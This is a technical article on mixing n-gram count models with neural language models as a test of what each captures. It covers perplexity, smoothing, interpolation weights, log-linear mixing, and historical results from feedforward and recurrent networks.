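# Interpolating n-gram and neural language models as a test of what each captures

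## The two kinds of model and the idea of the test

A language model assigns probabilities to text, nearly always one token at a time. A token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary. Tokens are whole words in the older literature, but current systems also use fragments of words. The model uses the tokens so far, called the context, to assign each vocabulary entry a probability of coming next. These probabilities add up to one and form the next-token distribution.

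There are two main ways to get the next-token distribution. A count-based, or n-gram, model estimates it from how often token sequences occurred in a corpus, while a neural model computes it with a trained network. Averaging the two models' probabilities often predicts unseen text better than using the network alone. *Infini-gram* (2024), whose count-based model matches sequences of any length in trillions of tokens, reports such improvements for networks with up to 70 billion parameters. This suggests that the network lacks something the counts contain, though how far that holds depends on what the averaging measures and what "lacks" means.

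### Scoring a prediction

Researchers score a language model on held-out text, meaning text that played no part in its training. For each token they take the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The average over all tokens is the cross-entropy, or simply the loss, and perplexity is its exponential:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln P(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})\Big)$$

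Lower is better for both loss and perplexity. Suppose the held-out text is "party on Tuesday", and the model gives its three tokens probabilities of 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4. With base-2 logarithms, their losses are 3, 1 and 2 bits. The average is 2 bits and the perplexity is 2² = 4, the same as for a model that spread its probability evenly over four tokens each time. One very low probability can raise both measures sharply. If the model had given "Tuesday" only 1/256, the average would be 4 bits and the perplexity 16.

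Most papers report gains as percentage reductions in perplexity. A given percentage reduction corresponds to the same number of bits per word whatever the starting perplexity. Goodman (2001), in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, equates a 20% reduction with 0.32 bits per word, and suspects that percentages are more commonly reported because they sound much better.

Perplexity per token also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose a second model gives the whole phrase the same probability, 1/64, but its tokenizer splits "Tuesday" into "Tues" and "day". The six bits are now spread over four tokens, so the average falls to 1.5 bits per token and the perplexity to about 2.8, although the prediction is no better. Dividing the total bits by the length of the text in bytes removes this difference. The phrase is 16 bytes long, including spaces, so both models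 score 6/16 = 0.375 bits per byte.

*The Pile* (2021), which introduced an 800-gigabyte training corpus, compares models in bits per byte. On the web portion of its held-out text, a model trained on the Pile scored 0.9989 and one trained on CC-100, another web collection, scored 1.0873. To get bits per byte from a per-token loss in natural logarithms, one divides the loss by ln 2 and by the average number of bytes per token. *The Life of a Token* (2026) puts that average at about four for predominantly English text, so one bit per byte is roughly equal to a perplexity of 16 per token. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, since bytes per token vary with the kind of text and the tokenizer.

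### Counting, and the trouble with zeros

An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens. An n-gram model assumes that only the last n − 1 tokens of the context matter. With n = 3, the trigram model, the estimate for a token *w* after *u v* is

$$P(w \mid u\,v) = \frac{C(u\,v\,w)}{C(u\,v)}$$

where C is the number of occurrences in the corpus. Goodman uses "party on Tuesday" to show where this breaks down. Say the corpus contains "party on" 20 times, never with "Tuesday" after it. The estimate for "Tuesday" is then zero, and a single zero makes the perplexity of the whole text infinite, however good the other predictions are. The formula also errs in the other direction. If "party on Stan" happened to turn up once, "Stan" gets 1/20, which is far too much.

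Trigrams that never appear in the training text are common. In *Exploiting Syntactic Structure for Natural Language Modeling*, a thesis on language models for speech recognition, Chelba (2000) cites figures for a training corpus of 38 million words and a vocabulary of 20,000 words. 32% of the trigrams in the test text were new, and about 70% of the trigrams in the training text had occurred only once.

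The remedies, known as smoothing, all take some probability from sequences that occurred in the corpus and give it to sequences that did not. Katz smoothing, for instance, reduces low counts by a formula that reserves a share of probability for unseen sequences, equal to the number of sequences seen exactly once divided by the size of the corpus. It distributes this share by backoff. If the corpus has no instance of "party on Tuesday", the model drops the first word and uses the counts for "on Tuesday", and if necessary those for "Tuesday" alone. Other methods always blend the estimates from long and short contexts, with a weight for each.

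Backoff has a weakness of its own, which Kneser-Ney smoothing addresses. "Francisco" is a frequent word, so a model that falls back on plain word frequency will give it a fair chance after "on". Yet it hardly ever follows anything except "San". Kneser-Ney smoothing therefore ranks words in the fallback by the number of different words they follow. In its interpolated form, for n = 2,

$$P(w \mid v) = \frac{\max(C(v\,w) - D,\ 0)}{C(v)} + \gamma(v)\,\frac{N(w)}{\sum_{w'} N(w')}$$

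where D is a fixed discount, N(w) is the number of distinct words that precede *w* in the corpus, and γ(v) makes the probabilities add up to one. Chen and Goodman, in *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling* (1996), had ranked the older methods by their cross-entropy on test text. In Goodman's later account of their joint work, variants of Kneser-Ney smoothing outperform all the others. He also tried values of n up to 20, on as many as 284 million words of training text, and found that performance levelled off between 5 and 7. The 5-gram Kneser-Ney model became a common partner for neural networks.

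### What a network shares between contexts

A count table keeps a separate row for each context. Instances of "reception on Friday" add no evidence to the row for "party on", and instances of "party on Monday" add no evidence for "Tuesday" in that row, although a reader would expect both to. Smoothing shares evidence between contexts only when they end in the same words.

A neural model shares evidence between similar words and contexts. Neubig and Dyer (2016) describe the simplest design in *Generalizing and Hybridizing Count-based and Neural Language Models*. The network replaces each context word with a vector, a list of numbers it has learned for that word. It joins the vectors, passes them through one or more layers of learned weights, and turns the result into a probability for every word in the vocabulary. Words that behave alike end up with similar vectors, and similar inputs tend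 to give similar outputs. As Bengio, Ducharme and Vincent (2000) pointed out, a word sequence that never occurred in training therefore still gets a high probability if its words resemble those of a sentence that did. Recurrent networks add a running summary of the sentence so far. Transformers, the design behind current large models, work from a long stretch of preceding tokens at once.

A neural model uses the same parameters for every context, so adjusting them for one context affects others, and the network may not reproduce exactly how often a particular phrase continued in a particular way. An n-gram table records that frequency directly. Counting also takes little computation, and Neubig and Dyer noted that even the largest neural models of 2016 had trained on a fraction of the text used for the largest count-based ones. They thought n-gram counts were probably sufficient for many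 of the regularities of language, which would let a neural network specialize in the rest.

### The mixture and the inference

Linear interpolation combines the two distributions with a single weight λ, the share of the mixture that goes to the counts:

$$P_{\text{mix}}(w \mid c) = \lambda\,P_{\text{count}}(w \mid c) + (1-\lambda)\,P_{\text{neural}}(w \mid c)$$

Here *c* is the context, and both models must use the same vocabulary. If the network gives "Tuesday" a probability of 1/4, the counts give it 1/2, and λ is 0.2, the mixture gives it 0.3. Researchers choose λ to minimise the loss on one portion of text and report perplexity on another. Rosenfeld (1996), in *A maximum entropy approach to adaptive statistical language modelling*, observes that an error of about 5% in the weight hardly matters and that several hundred words are enough to set it. He adds that linear interpolation "cannot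 hurt", because a weight of zero gives the original model back. This is guaranteed only on the text used to set the weight, but it also holds for new text if the tuning text is large and representative.

Suppose the best weight on the counts is well above zero and perplexity on fresh text falls. A small weight helps whenever the ratio of the counts' probability for the actual next token to the network's averages more than one. Only the counts were added to the network's prediction, so they must have supplied something its distribution lacked. The usual conclusion, that the network itself lacks what the counts hold, goes a step further and is open to several interpretations.

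A software licence might occur thousands of times in the reference corpus, the text from which the n-gram counts are taken. If the network gives the next word of a passage in the licence a probability of 0.6 and the counts give it 1, interpolating with a weight of 0.25 on the counts raises the probability to 0.7. Perhaps the network didn't store the passage in its parameters during training because it lacked capacity or didn't see the passage often enough. In that case, it never learned the statistics, and querying it differently would not recover them.

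But the network's parameters may still encode the passage. The network might continue the licence word for word when given a longer stretch of it, but divide its probability among several plausible continuations in this shorter context. It would then have learned the statistics without using them fully in its output here. Perplexity depends only on the output, so other evidence is needed to distinguish this case from a failure to learn.

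Alternatively, the licence may be absent from the network's training data. The gain would then reflect a difference between two bodies of text, and interpolation might bring no such gain if the same network were trained on the reference corpus. Taking the counts from the network's own training data rules this out, so the meaning of any interpolation result depends heavily on the choice of reference corpus.

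### The same argument before neural models

The inference predates competitive neural language models. Rosenfeld recommended interpolation as the quickest test of a new source of information. One builds a simple model that uses the source, mixes it with the current model, and checks the weight the new model gets, which will be close to zero if the source is useless. His own candidate was the trigger pair, in which one word's appearance earlier in a document raises the probability of a related word, as "stock" does for "bond". Mixing a trigger model with a trigram model cut perplexity on *Wall Street Journal* text from 170 to 153.

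Rosenfeld had the opposite concern, that a small gain does not prove that a source holds little information. A single global weight applies the source "blindly", whether it is strong or weak in a given context. When he combined sources under a maximum-entropy model, which imposes the statistics of each source as constraints on a single distribution, perplexity fell 32–39% below his baseline. That model used more than triggers, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest how much information a linear mixture can leave unused.

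Chelba's thesis applied the test to a model of sentence structure. In *Refinement of a Structured Language Model*, Chelba and Jelinek motivate the model with a sentence that begins "the contract ended with a loss of 7 cents after". A trigram model has to predict "after" from "7 cents". "Contract ended" is a better clue, but it is too far back for even a 7-gram to use. Their structured language model builds partial parses as it moves through the sentence and predicts each word from the two most recent exposed headwords, the main words of the phrases completed so far. Chelba and Jelinek then mixed this model with a trigram model trained under the same conditions. In the results below, λ is the trigram's share.

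| Test text | Training words | Trigram perplexity | Structured model perplexity | Mixture perplexity | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 20 million | 147.8 | 144.1 | 132.8 | 0.4 |
| Broadcast News | 14 million | 217.8 | 221.7 | 202.4 | 0.4 |
| Switchboard (telephone speech) | 2.29 million | 68.56 | 71.04 | 65.35 | 0.4 |
| Penn Treebank | 0.93 million | 167.14 | 153.76 | 147.70 | 0.36 |

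The mixture beat both of its component models on every corpus, including the two where the structured model alone was worse than the trigram. On the *Wall Street Journal* text, re-estimating the structured model's parameters lowered that model's perplexity by 5% but the mixture's by only 2%, so part of the improvement duplicated what the trigram already captured. Chelba concluded that "although overlapping, the two models successfully complement each other."

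He had more than perplexity to support this, because the design of the structured model shows what it discards. In the correct parse of the contract sentence, the exposed headwords are "contract" and "ended", so the model does not use "7 cents" to predict the next word. Averaging over several parses recovers some of the lost information, but the structured model still often fails to use information that the trigram restores. The design of a neural network that takes the last two words as input, along with everything before them, does not reveal any such omission.

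Chelba's speech-recognition tests on the same *Wall Street Journal* material also show that gains from mixing are harder to interpret when one model has trained on extra text. Mixing the initial structured model with a trigram trained on the same 20 million words lowered its word error rate from 14.6% to 14.3%. With a trigram trained on about 40 million words, the rate fell from 14.4% to 13.0%. Some of that larger improvement presumably came from text on which the structured model had never trained, but it is hard to tell how much, because the larger trigram had also produced the candidate transcriptions and the test set had only 3,446 words. After three rounds of re-estimation, mixing in the smaller trigram raised the error rate from 13.8% to 14.3%.

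## How mixing changes the loss

Interpolation changes the loss through only two numbers per token, the probabilities that the two models gave to the token that actually came next. Write *p* for the network's probability and *q* for the counts'. The mixture gives the token (1 − λ)p + λq, so the loss on that token falls by

$$g(\lambda) = \ln\big((1-\lambda)p + \lambda q\big) - \ln p = \ln\big(1 + \lambda(r-1)\big), \qquad r = \frac{q}{p}$$

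This gain is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. For a given weight, the gain depends only on the likelihood ratio r. A token whose probability is 0.5 under the network and 1 under the counts gains as much as one with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02, because r is 2 for both. With λ = 0.2, each gains ln 1.2, or about 0.18 nats. The mixture does better than the network on exactly those tokens where r exceeds 1, and the weight changes only the size of each gain or loss.

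### When a small weight helps

Over a text of N tokens the average gain is

$$G(\lambda) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\big(1+\lambda(r_i-1)\big)$$

At λ = 0 this is zero, since the mixture is then just the network. Its slope there is the average of r − 1. The second derivative of each term is −(r − 1)²/(1 + λ(r − 1))², which is never positive, so the curve is concave.

If the mean ratio is above 1, the curve rises at first, so a small enough weight lowers the loss. If the mean ratio is 1 or less, the curve starts flat or falling and never rises above zero, so no weight lowers the loss.

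The same condition applies outside language modelling. In *Boosting Density Estimation*, Rosset and Segal build a statistical model of a data set by repeatedly mixing in another simple model with its own weight. They show that a candidate improves the fit to the training data if the ratio of its probability to the current model's, averaged over the data points, is above 1. If no candidate meets this condition, the current model is already the best weighted average of the candidates. In their experiments on yeast gene activity and US census records, the fit improved quickly while the mean ratio was large, and stopped improving as it fell to 1.

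A network that had learned the true next-token distribution could not gain from any partner. Let P(w) be the network's probability for each token w in some context and Q(w) the counts'. If tokens really do occur with probabilities P, the expected ratio is

$$\sum_{w:\,P(w)>0} P(w)\,\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)} = \sum_{w:\,P(w)>0} Q(w) \le 1$$

If the ratio is above 1 for one token, it must be below 1 for at least one other. Suppose only three words can follow "party on", and the network gives "Friday" 0.5, "Monday" 0.25 and "Saturday" 0.25. The counts give them 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, so the ratios of count probability to network probability are 0.4, 0.8 and 2.4. If the network's probabilities are the true ones, the expected ratio is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 2.4 = 1, and mixing in the counts cannot lower the expected loss.

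Now suppose the network is wrong, and the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The expected ratio rises to 1.24, so a small weight on the counts lowers the expected loss. Yet the counts are the worse model here. Their expected loss exceeds the true distribution's by 0.23 nats, and the network's exceeds it by only 0.10. They help because they depart from the network in the right direction, towards "Saturday". With T for the true distribution, and a network that gives every token some probability, the general rule is

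$$E[r] - 1 = \sum_w \frac{\big(T(w)-P(w)\big)\big(Q(w)-P(w)\big)}{P(w)}$$

A word adds to the sum if the truth and the counts both lie on the same side of the network's estimate. Dividing by P(w) gives the most weight to words to which the network assigns low probability. A reliable gain on new text therefore shows that some of the network's probabilities are wrong, and that the counts differ from them in the right direction often enough to improve the predictions. The counts may still be inaccurate, and an overconfident network can gain even from being mixed with a model that has no information about the text.

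### How a few tokens pay for many

A token's loss rises most when the n-gram model gives it zero probability. The increase is then −ln(1 − λ), whatever probability the network gave the token. At λ = 0.1 that is 0.105 nats, so mixing can raise the perplexity of a whole text by at most a factor of 1/0.9, about 11%. Reductions in loss have no such limit. If the network gives the actual token a probability of one in a million and the n-gram model gives it a probability of 1, mixing at the same weight lowers the token's loss by 11.5 nats, over a hundred times the largest possible increase.

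An invented text of four tokens shows what this does to perplexity.

| Token | Network (p) | Counts (q) | Ratio (r) | Gain at λ = 0.1, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.020 |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.105 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.9 | 90 | +2.293 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.83 | −0.017 |

By any ordinary comparison, the network is far better than the counts. It gives the higher probability on three of the four tokens, and the counts' perplexity is infinite because they give token B zero probability. The network's perplexity is (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.01 × 0.6)^(−1/4), or about 5.37. With a weight of λ = 0.1 on the counts, the four probabilities become 0.49, 0.36, 0.099 and 0.59, and perplexity falls to 3.14. The best weight is about 0.44, which lowers it to 2.57. Even with 98% of the weight on the counts, the mixture has slightly lower perplexity than the network alone.

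All of the gain comes from token C. Without it, the ratios average 0.54 and the best weight is zero. Mixing can still lower the total loss when tokens like C are rare. At λ = 0.1, the 2.29 nats gained on C offset the largest possible increase in loss on 21 other tokens, and with smaller weights the gain on C can offset it on almost 89.

The mean ratio in the example is 22.9. Extending the initial slope linearly to λ = 0.1 would predict a gain of 2.19 nats per token, about four times the actual 0.54. The mean ratio determines whether a small weight helps, but it is a poor predictor of how much. It is also hard to estimate from a short text, because a few tokens with very small *p* can dominate it.

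*KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) measured such an imbalance on real text, using a similarity-based memory instead of an n-gram model. A network with 117 million parameters turns every context in a collection of Wikipedia articles into a vector and stores it with the token that followed. To predict a new token, the system finds stored contexts with nearby vectors and converts the tokens that followed them into a distribution, giving closer matches more weight. Mixing this in with λ = 0.25 lowered validation perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6. But in a sample of articles examined token by token, only 42% of tokens became more probable, while 58% became less probable. Among verbs, pronouns and adjectives, fewer than 40% improved.

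The formula gives a rough idea of the size of the gains and losses. A fall in perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6 lowers the loss by an average of 0.161 nats per token, and at λ = 0.25 mixing can raise the loss on any token by at most 0.288 nats. If both results held on the same text, the loss on the tokens that improved must have fallen by an average of between 0.38 and 0.78 nats.

Mixing lowers perplexity because large improvements on a few tokens outweigh slightly worse predictions on most, but readers may not prefer the resulting text. Three professional editors compared 45 pairs of continuations, one written by the network alone and one by the mixture, and preferred the network's version 51% of the time. According to the study, the slightly worse predictions cancel out the large improvements over a long generated passage.

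### Fitting a fixed weight

Because the average gain is concave in λ, a search cannot get stuck on a lesser peak. The usual method is expectation-maximisation (EM), which treats each token as if it had come from one of the two models, picked at random with probability λ for the counts. Given the current weight, the probability that token *i* came from the counts is

$$s_i = \frac{\lambda q_i}{\lambda q_i + (1-\lambda)p_i}$$

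The new weight is the average of these shares, and the procedure repeats until the weight stops changing. No round can raise the loss. On the four-token text, starting from λ = 0.5, the shares are 0.44, 0, 0.99 and 0.45. Their average is 0.472, and the next two rounds give 0.458 and 0.451, as the weight converges to 0.444. In a mailing-list exchange about the SRILM toolkit for n-gram models, *how do the script compute-best-mix work?*, Stolcke (2012) describes the toolkit's fitting script as an EM algorithm that leaves the component models unchanged.

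Each round of EM multiplies λ by the average ratio of the counts' probability to the current mixture's. The weight settles when that average equals 1, at which point extra weight on the counts no longer lowers the loss. Rosset and Segal prove the same property for each model their procedure has just added. EM never changes a weight of zero, so the search has to start strictly between 0 and 1. Otherwise the starting point hardly matters. In smoothing experiments that used the same kind of search, *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* found that the initial weight changed the result by less than 0.001 bits, and fixed that weight at 0.5.

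Other search methods also work. Pusateri, Van Gysel and colleagues (2019), in *Connecting and Comparing Language Model Interpolation Techniques*, used a gradient-based optimiser to combine n-gram models from different domains. For a smart speaker's language model with 32 components, fitted weights gave a test perplexity of 10.7, compared with 19.0 for equal weights. On news text divided into ten clusters, the difference was much smaller, 91.9 compared with 97.5. They also point out that using a single fixed weight assumes the context carries no information about which component to trust. Weights that vary by context drop this assumption.

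The curve is fairly flat near its peak. In the four-token example, any weight between 0.3 and 0.6 keeps perplexity within 3% of the best value, which is why Rosenfeld could report that a small error in the weight hardly matters. The flatness also makes the fitted weight a poor measure of a model's quality. *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (2013) interpolated all of its models at once, with weights tuned on held-out data. A backoff model with poor perplexity of its own received a relatively high weight, and the Kneser-Ney baseline received a fairly small one. A model's weight depends on what it adds to the others, so a good model can receive a small weight if the others already make the same predictions.

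If a fitted mixture does worse than one of its components on the tuning text, something has gone wrong. In another SRILM mailing-list exchange, about a tuned mixture that seemed no better than one of its components, Venkataraman treats such a result as a sign of corrupted probability files. To give a fair score on new text, an experiment should use separate texts for training the models, tuning the weight and measuring the reported perplexity, as Goodman did.

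Fitting the weight on the text that supplied the counts gives the n-gram model too much weight. If a context occurs only once in the corpus, the unsmoothed counts give the word that followed it a probability of 1. That prediction is correct on the same corpus, but in new text the context may well continue differently. Such contexts are common, as Chelba's figures for trigrams suggest, and longer contexts repeat even less often. In the extreme case, *q* is 1 for every token, so every ratio is at least 1 and the best weight is 1 however good the network is. Smoothing weakens the effect but does not remove it, because the discounted counts still include the token that the model has to predict.

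Neubig and Dyer faced this problem when training a network to set the mixture weights. They warn that a network trained on the same text as the counts would "learn to trust the count-based distributions too much." They divided the training text into ten parts and predicted each part with counts from the other nine, so that no token contributed to its own estimate. Chelba and Jelinek used a simpler split to combine n-gram estimates of different lengths, taking counts from about 90% of the training text and fitting the weights on the other 10%. The opposite error can occur if the neural model was trained on the tuning text but the counts come from other text. In that case, *p* is too high and the fitted weight is too low.

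### Averaging and multiplying

Linear interpolation adds weighted probabilities. Log-linear interpolation multiplies powers of them instead:

$$P_{\text{log}}(w \mid c) = \frac{P_{\text{neural}}(w \mid c)^{1-\lambda}\,P_{\text{count}}(w \mid c)^{\lambda}}{Z(c)}, \qquad Z(c) = \sum_x P_{\text{neural}}(x \mid c)^{1-\lambda}\,P_{\text{count}}(x \mid c)^{\lambda}$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the products were not divided by Z, they would add up to less than one whenever the models disagree, so they would not form a distribution.

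Suppose one model assigns probabilities of 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04 to the three tokens in a vocabulary, and another assigns 0.04, 0.32 and 0.64. With equal weights, linear mixing gives 0.34, 0.32 and 0.34. Log-linear mixing takes the geometric means, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.16, and divides them by their sum, 0.64, to give 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The second token, to which both models assign 0.32, is therefore the least likely under linear mixing but the most likely under log-linear mixing. The other two tokens, each favoured by only one model, get a higher probability under linear mixing, at 0.34 against 0.25.

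A log-linear mixture gives zero probability to any token that the n-gram counts give zero, as long as the weight on the counts is above 0. On the four-token text, token B would make the log-linear mixture's perplexity infinite, while the linear mixture's loss on B would exceed the neural model's by at most −ln(1 − λ). Unsmoothed counts can therefore be used in a linear mixture, but they need smoothing before they can be used in a log-linear one.

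When both models give every token some probability, a small log-linear weight helps if the average of ln r on the text is higher than the network's own distribution predicts. A small linear weight helps if the average of r itself is higher than its predicted value, which is 1. Taking the logarithm greatly reduces the influence of a single token with a ratio of 90 but gives much more influence to tokens with ratios close to zero.

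Heafield, Geigle and colleagues compared the two methods in *Normalized Log-Linear Interpolation of Backoff Language Models is Efficient*, using sets of 5-gram models. Most of the models were trained on a single source, such as one newswire or one year of crawled news. Unlike the news set, the set for TED talks also included a model trained on all the text together. They fitted weights separately for each kind of text. Of the two linear columns below, "exact" gives results from querying every component model for each prediction, and "merged" gives results from approximating the mixture with a single n-gram table.

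| Test text | Best single model | Linear, exact | Linear, merged | Log-linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TED talks | 80.69 | 76.93 | 75.91 | 72.58 |
| News | 139.94 | 110.95 | 107.69 | 124.63 |

Log-linear mixing did better on the talks and clearly worse on the news. None of the sources consisted of TED talks, but some closely matched the news test. The researchers suggest that log-linear mixing may do best when every corpus comes from outside the test domain, "since it favors agreement by all models", and leave the idea to future work. This explanation fits the three-token example, in which a linear mixture better preserves one model's special knowledge. But every component here was an n-gram model, so the results are only indirect evidence about mixing a neural model with an n-gram model. The researchers found no significant difference in translation quality when they used the mixtures in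 a Romanian–English translation system.

Log-linear weights also took far longer to fit, 600 minutes against less than one for linear weights, because every trial weight changes Z, and each Z is a sum over the vocabulary. Heafield and colleagues saved much of this work with a shortcut that depends on backoff. Most word sequences appear in none of the tables, so they could compute Z for a long context from Z for a shorter one, with a correction for the few sequences that do appear. This shortcut doesn't work for a neural network. The SRILM mailing-list thread *Optimizing Weights in Log-Linear Interpolation* describes a faster alternative, fitting the linear weight and using it in the log-linear model.

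Computing the perplexity of a linear mixture requires only the values of *p* and *q* for each actual token, whereas a log-linear mixture requires both complete distributions at every position. This is another reason, besides the problem of zero probabilities, to choose linear interpolation when mixing a large network with counts from a huge corpus.

### How large is a gain?

The choice of measure affects how impressive a result looks. In one experiment, *Infini-gram* mixed Llama-2 70B, a 70-billion-parameter network, with n-gram counts from the training portion of the Pile, which lowered test perplexity from 4.65 to 4.20. The table compares this result with a hypothetical one that has the same gain in nats but starts from a much higher perplexity.

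| Measure | 4.65 to 4.20 | 20 to 18.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Nats per token | 0.102 | 0.102 |
| Bits per token | 0.147 | 0.147 |
| Reduction in perplexity | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| Reduction in (perplexity − 1) | 12.3% | 10.2% |
| Reduction in loss | 6.6% | 3.4% |

A gain of 0.102 nats means that the mixture assigns the actual token about 1.11 times the probability the network does, as a geometric average over the text. The percentage reduction in perplexity is another measure of the same gain, and for small gains it is nearly proportional to the gain in nats or bits. Goodman puts the limit of this approximation at about 0.2 bits.

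*Infini-gram* reports the Llama-2 result as a 12% improvement because it subtracts one from each perplexity before calculating the percentage reduction. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, so the percentage is the share of the gap to perfect prediction that the mixture closes. No model can close the whole gap, since real text is not completely predictable. Subtracting one makes little difference when perplexity is high and a lot when it is low. A fall from 2 to 1.81 is again worth about 0.102 nats, but counts as an improvement of roughly 19%. For the smallest network in the same experiments, the 117-million-parameter GPT-2, perplexity fell from 22.86 to 13.58, a 41% reduction in perplexity and a 42% reduction in perplexity minus one. The measure therefore enlarges the gains of strong networks more than those of weak ones, and understates how much the gains shrink as networks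 get stronger.

Percentage reductions in loss are even harder to compare between papers, because the same gain is a larger share of a smaller loss. *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* reports that its best combination lowers perplexity by about 35% from the baseline, or cross-entropy by about 10%. The 35% reduction in perplexity equals 0.62 bits per word, which is about 10% of the baseline's cross-entropy of about six bits per word. If the baseline had been three bits, the same gain would have been about 20%.

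## Gains from smoothed n-gram models, from early networks to transformers

Between 2003 and 2021, several groups mixed neural models with smoothed n-gram models that use at most four words of context. In most of these experiments, both models were trained on the same text, so extra data cannot explain the gains. The largest reductions in perplexity were about 20%, in experiments from 2010 and 2011. By 2019, adding an n-gram model reduced a transformer's perplexity by only about 1%.

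### A feedforward network and a trigram

In *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) trained feedforward networks on 800,000 words of the Brown corpus, a varied collection of English texts. These networks take a fixed number of preceding words as input. Words that occurred three times or fewer were merged into one symbol, which left a vocabulary of 16,383. The trigram model, which blended the frequencies of single words, pairs and triples from the same training words, had a perplexity of 336 on the test text. Every mixture weighted the network and the trigram model equally (λ = 0.5). In the results below, hidden units are the intermediate values a network computes between its input and its output.

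| Words of context | Hidden units | Numbers per word vector | Network perplexity | Mixture perplexity | Gain, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | none | 60 | 310 | 272 | 0.131 |
| 2 | 50 | 30 | 293 | 270 | 0.082 |
| 4 | 50 | 30 | 279 | 259 | 0.074 |
| 4 | 100 | 30 | 276 | 252 | 0.091 |
| 4 | 50 | 60 | 268 | 257 | 0.042 |

All five networks improved, including the one that used only two words of context. That network had the same two words and the same training text as the trigram model, yet its perplexity still fell from 293 to 270. The trigram model can only have helped by turning the same information into different probabilities. Bengio and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of model make errors (low probabilities for words that did occur) in different places.

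The weakest network gained most and the strongest gained least, but gains did not fall steadily between them. The network with 100 hidden units gained more than two weaker ones, and it produced the best mixture even though another network had lower perplexity alone. The interpolation weight was not tuned, so some of this unevenness may come from λ = 0.5 suiting some networks better than others.

The paper's headline comparison also depends on mixing. The reported advantage of about 24% compares the best n-gram model, which groups words into classes and has a perplexity of 312, with a mixture of the neural network and a trigram, which has a perplexity of 252. The network alone has a perplexity of 276, and the n-gram model's is only 13% higher than that. The trigram therefore accounts for over two-fifths of the reported advantage, measured in nats.

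A second experiment used 14 million words of Associated Press news. Training took about three weeks on 40 processors and made only five passes through the text. The mixture reached a perplexity of 109, compared with 132 for the trigram model and 117 for the best Kneser-Ney model. Bengio and colleagues reported no result for the network alone, so the experiment does not show how much adding the counts helped.

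### Recurrent networks and the 5-gram model

In *Recurrent neural network based language model*, Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues (2010) reported that a mixture of several recurrent networks had roughly half the perplexity of a good backoff model. To measure what the backoff model could add to the networks, they trained recurrent networks and a 5-gram Kneser-Ney model on the same 6.4 million words of newspaper text. The 5-gram model had a perplexity of 221 on held-out text, and its weight was 0.25 in every mixture with the networks.

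| Hidden units | Words merged as rare | Network perplexity | Mixture perplexity | Gain, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | fewer than 20 occurrences | 229 | 186 | 0.208 |
| 90 | fewer than 10 | 202 | 173 | 0.155 |
| 250 | fewer than 2 | 176 | 156 | 0.121 |
| 250 | fewer than 5 | 173 | 155 | 0.110 |
| 400 | fewer than 10 | 171 | 152 | 0.118 |
| Average of three networks | | 151 | 143 | 0.054 |

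Because the text, the n-gram model and the interpolation weight stay the same throughout, these results are a better test than any comparison between papers of whether stronger networks gain less. The gain roughly halves between the smallest network and the larger single networks, and halves again for the average of three networks. The fixed weight may exaggerate the decline a little, because a strong network would probably do better with less weight on the n-gram model.

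The gain may also come from how the networks handled rare words. To save computation, they merged rare words into a single token and divided its probability equally among them, whereas the 5-gram model could estimate many of those words separately. The smallest network merged the most words and gained the most. But merging was probably not the main cause, since between the two networks with 250 hidden units, the one that merged fewer words gained slightly more.

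Averaging networks also provides a useful control. The best single network had a perplexity of 171. Adding the 5-gram model lowered this to 152, while averaging three networks instead lowered it to 151. Adding two networks trained on the same text therefore helped about as much as adding the n-gram model. Much of the n-gram model's gain could come from averaging models whose errors differ, rather than from count information that the network lacks. Adding the 5-gram model to the three averaged networks still lowered perplexity from 151 to 143, a little under half of its original gain in nats.

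The following year, Mikolov, Kombrink and colleagues (2011), in *Extensions of Recurrent Neural Network Language Model*, compared a feedforward network, a recurrent network, and a recurrent network trained with backpropagation through time on two standard corpora. Backpropagation through time carries each prediction error back through several earlier words so that the network learns what to retain. On Penn Treebank text, with about 930,000 training tokens, the 5-gram model had a perplexity of 141. Mixing each network with the 5-gram model lowered perplexity from 141 to 118 for the feedforward network, from 137 to 113 for the first recurrent network, and from 123 to 106 for the one trained with backpropagation through time. On Switchboard telephone speech, with about 4 million training words, the 5-gram model had a perplexity of 92.9, and mixing lowered the networks' perplexities, in the same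 order, from 85.1 to 77.5, from 81.3 to 75.4, and from 77.5 to 72.5.

The Switchboard gains fall with each improvement in the network, from 0.094 to 0.075 to 0.067 nats. On Penn Treebank the gain first rises, from 0.178 to 0.193 nats, and then falls to 0.149. The paper also tested a faster output layer that sorts the vocabulary into classes and predicts the class before the word. With 30 classes, the recurrent network had a perplexity of 134 alone and 112 with the 5-gram model, compared with 123 and 106 for the full version. The faster layer therefore raised perplexity by 11 points before mixing but only 6 afterwards, which suggests that the n-gram model compensated for some of the lost accuracy.

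### Why equally good models gain different amounts

Mikolov, Deoras and colleagues (2011), in *Empirical Evaluation and Combination of Advanced Language Modeling Techniques*, mixed the same 5-gram model with many other models of Penn Treebank text. Alone, a feedforward network and a maximum-entropy model that used 5-gram features had perplexities of 141.8 and 142.1. Mixing in the 5-gram model lowered the network's perplexity to 114.8 but the maximum-entropy model's only to 138.7. A random forest, which averages many decision trees over short word sequences, started lower than both, at 131.9, but mixing reduced its perplexity by only 0.6.

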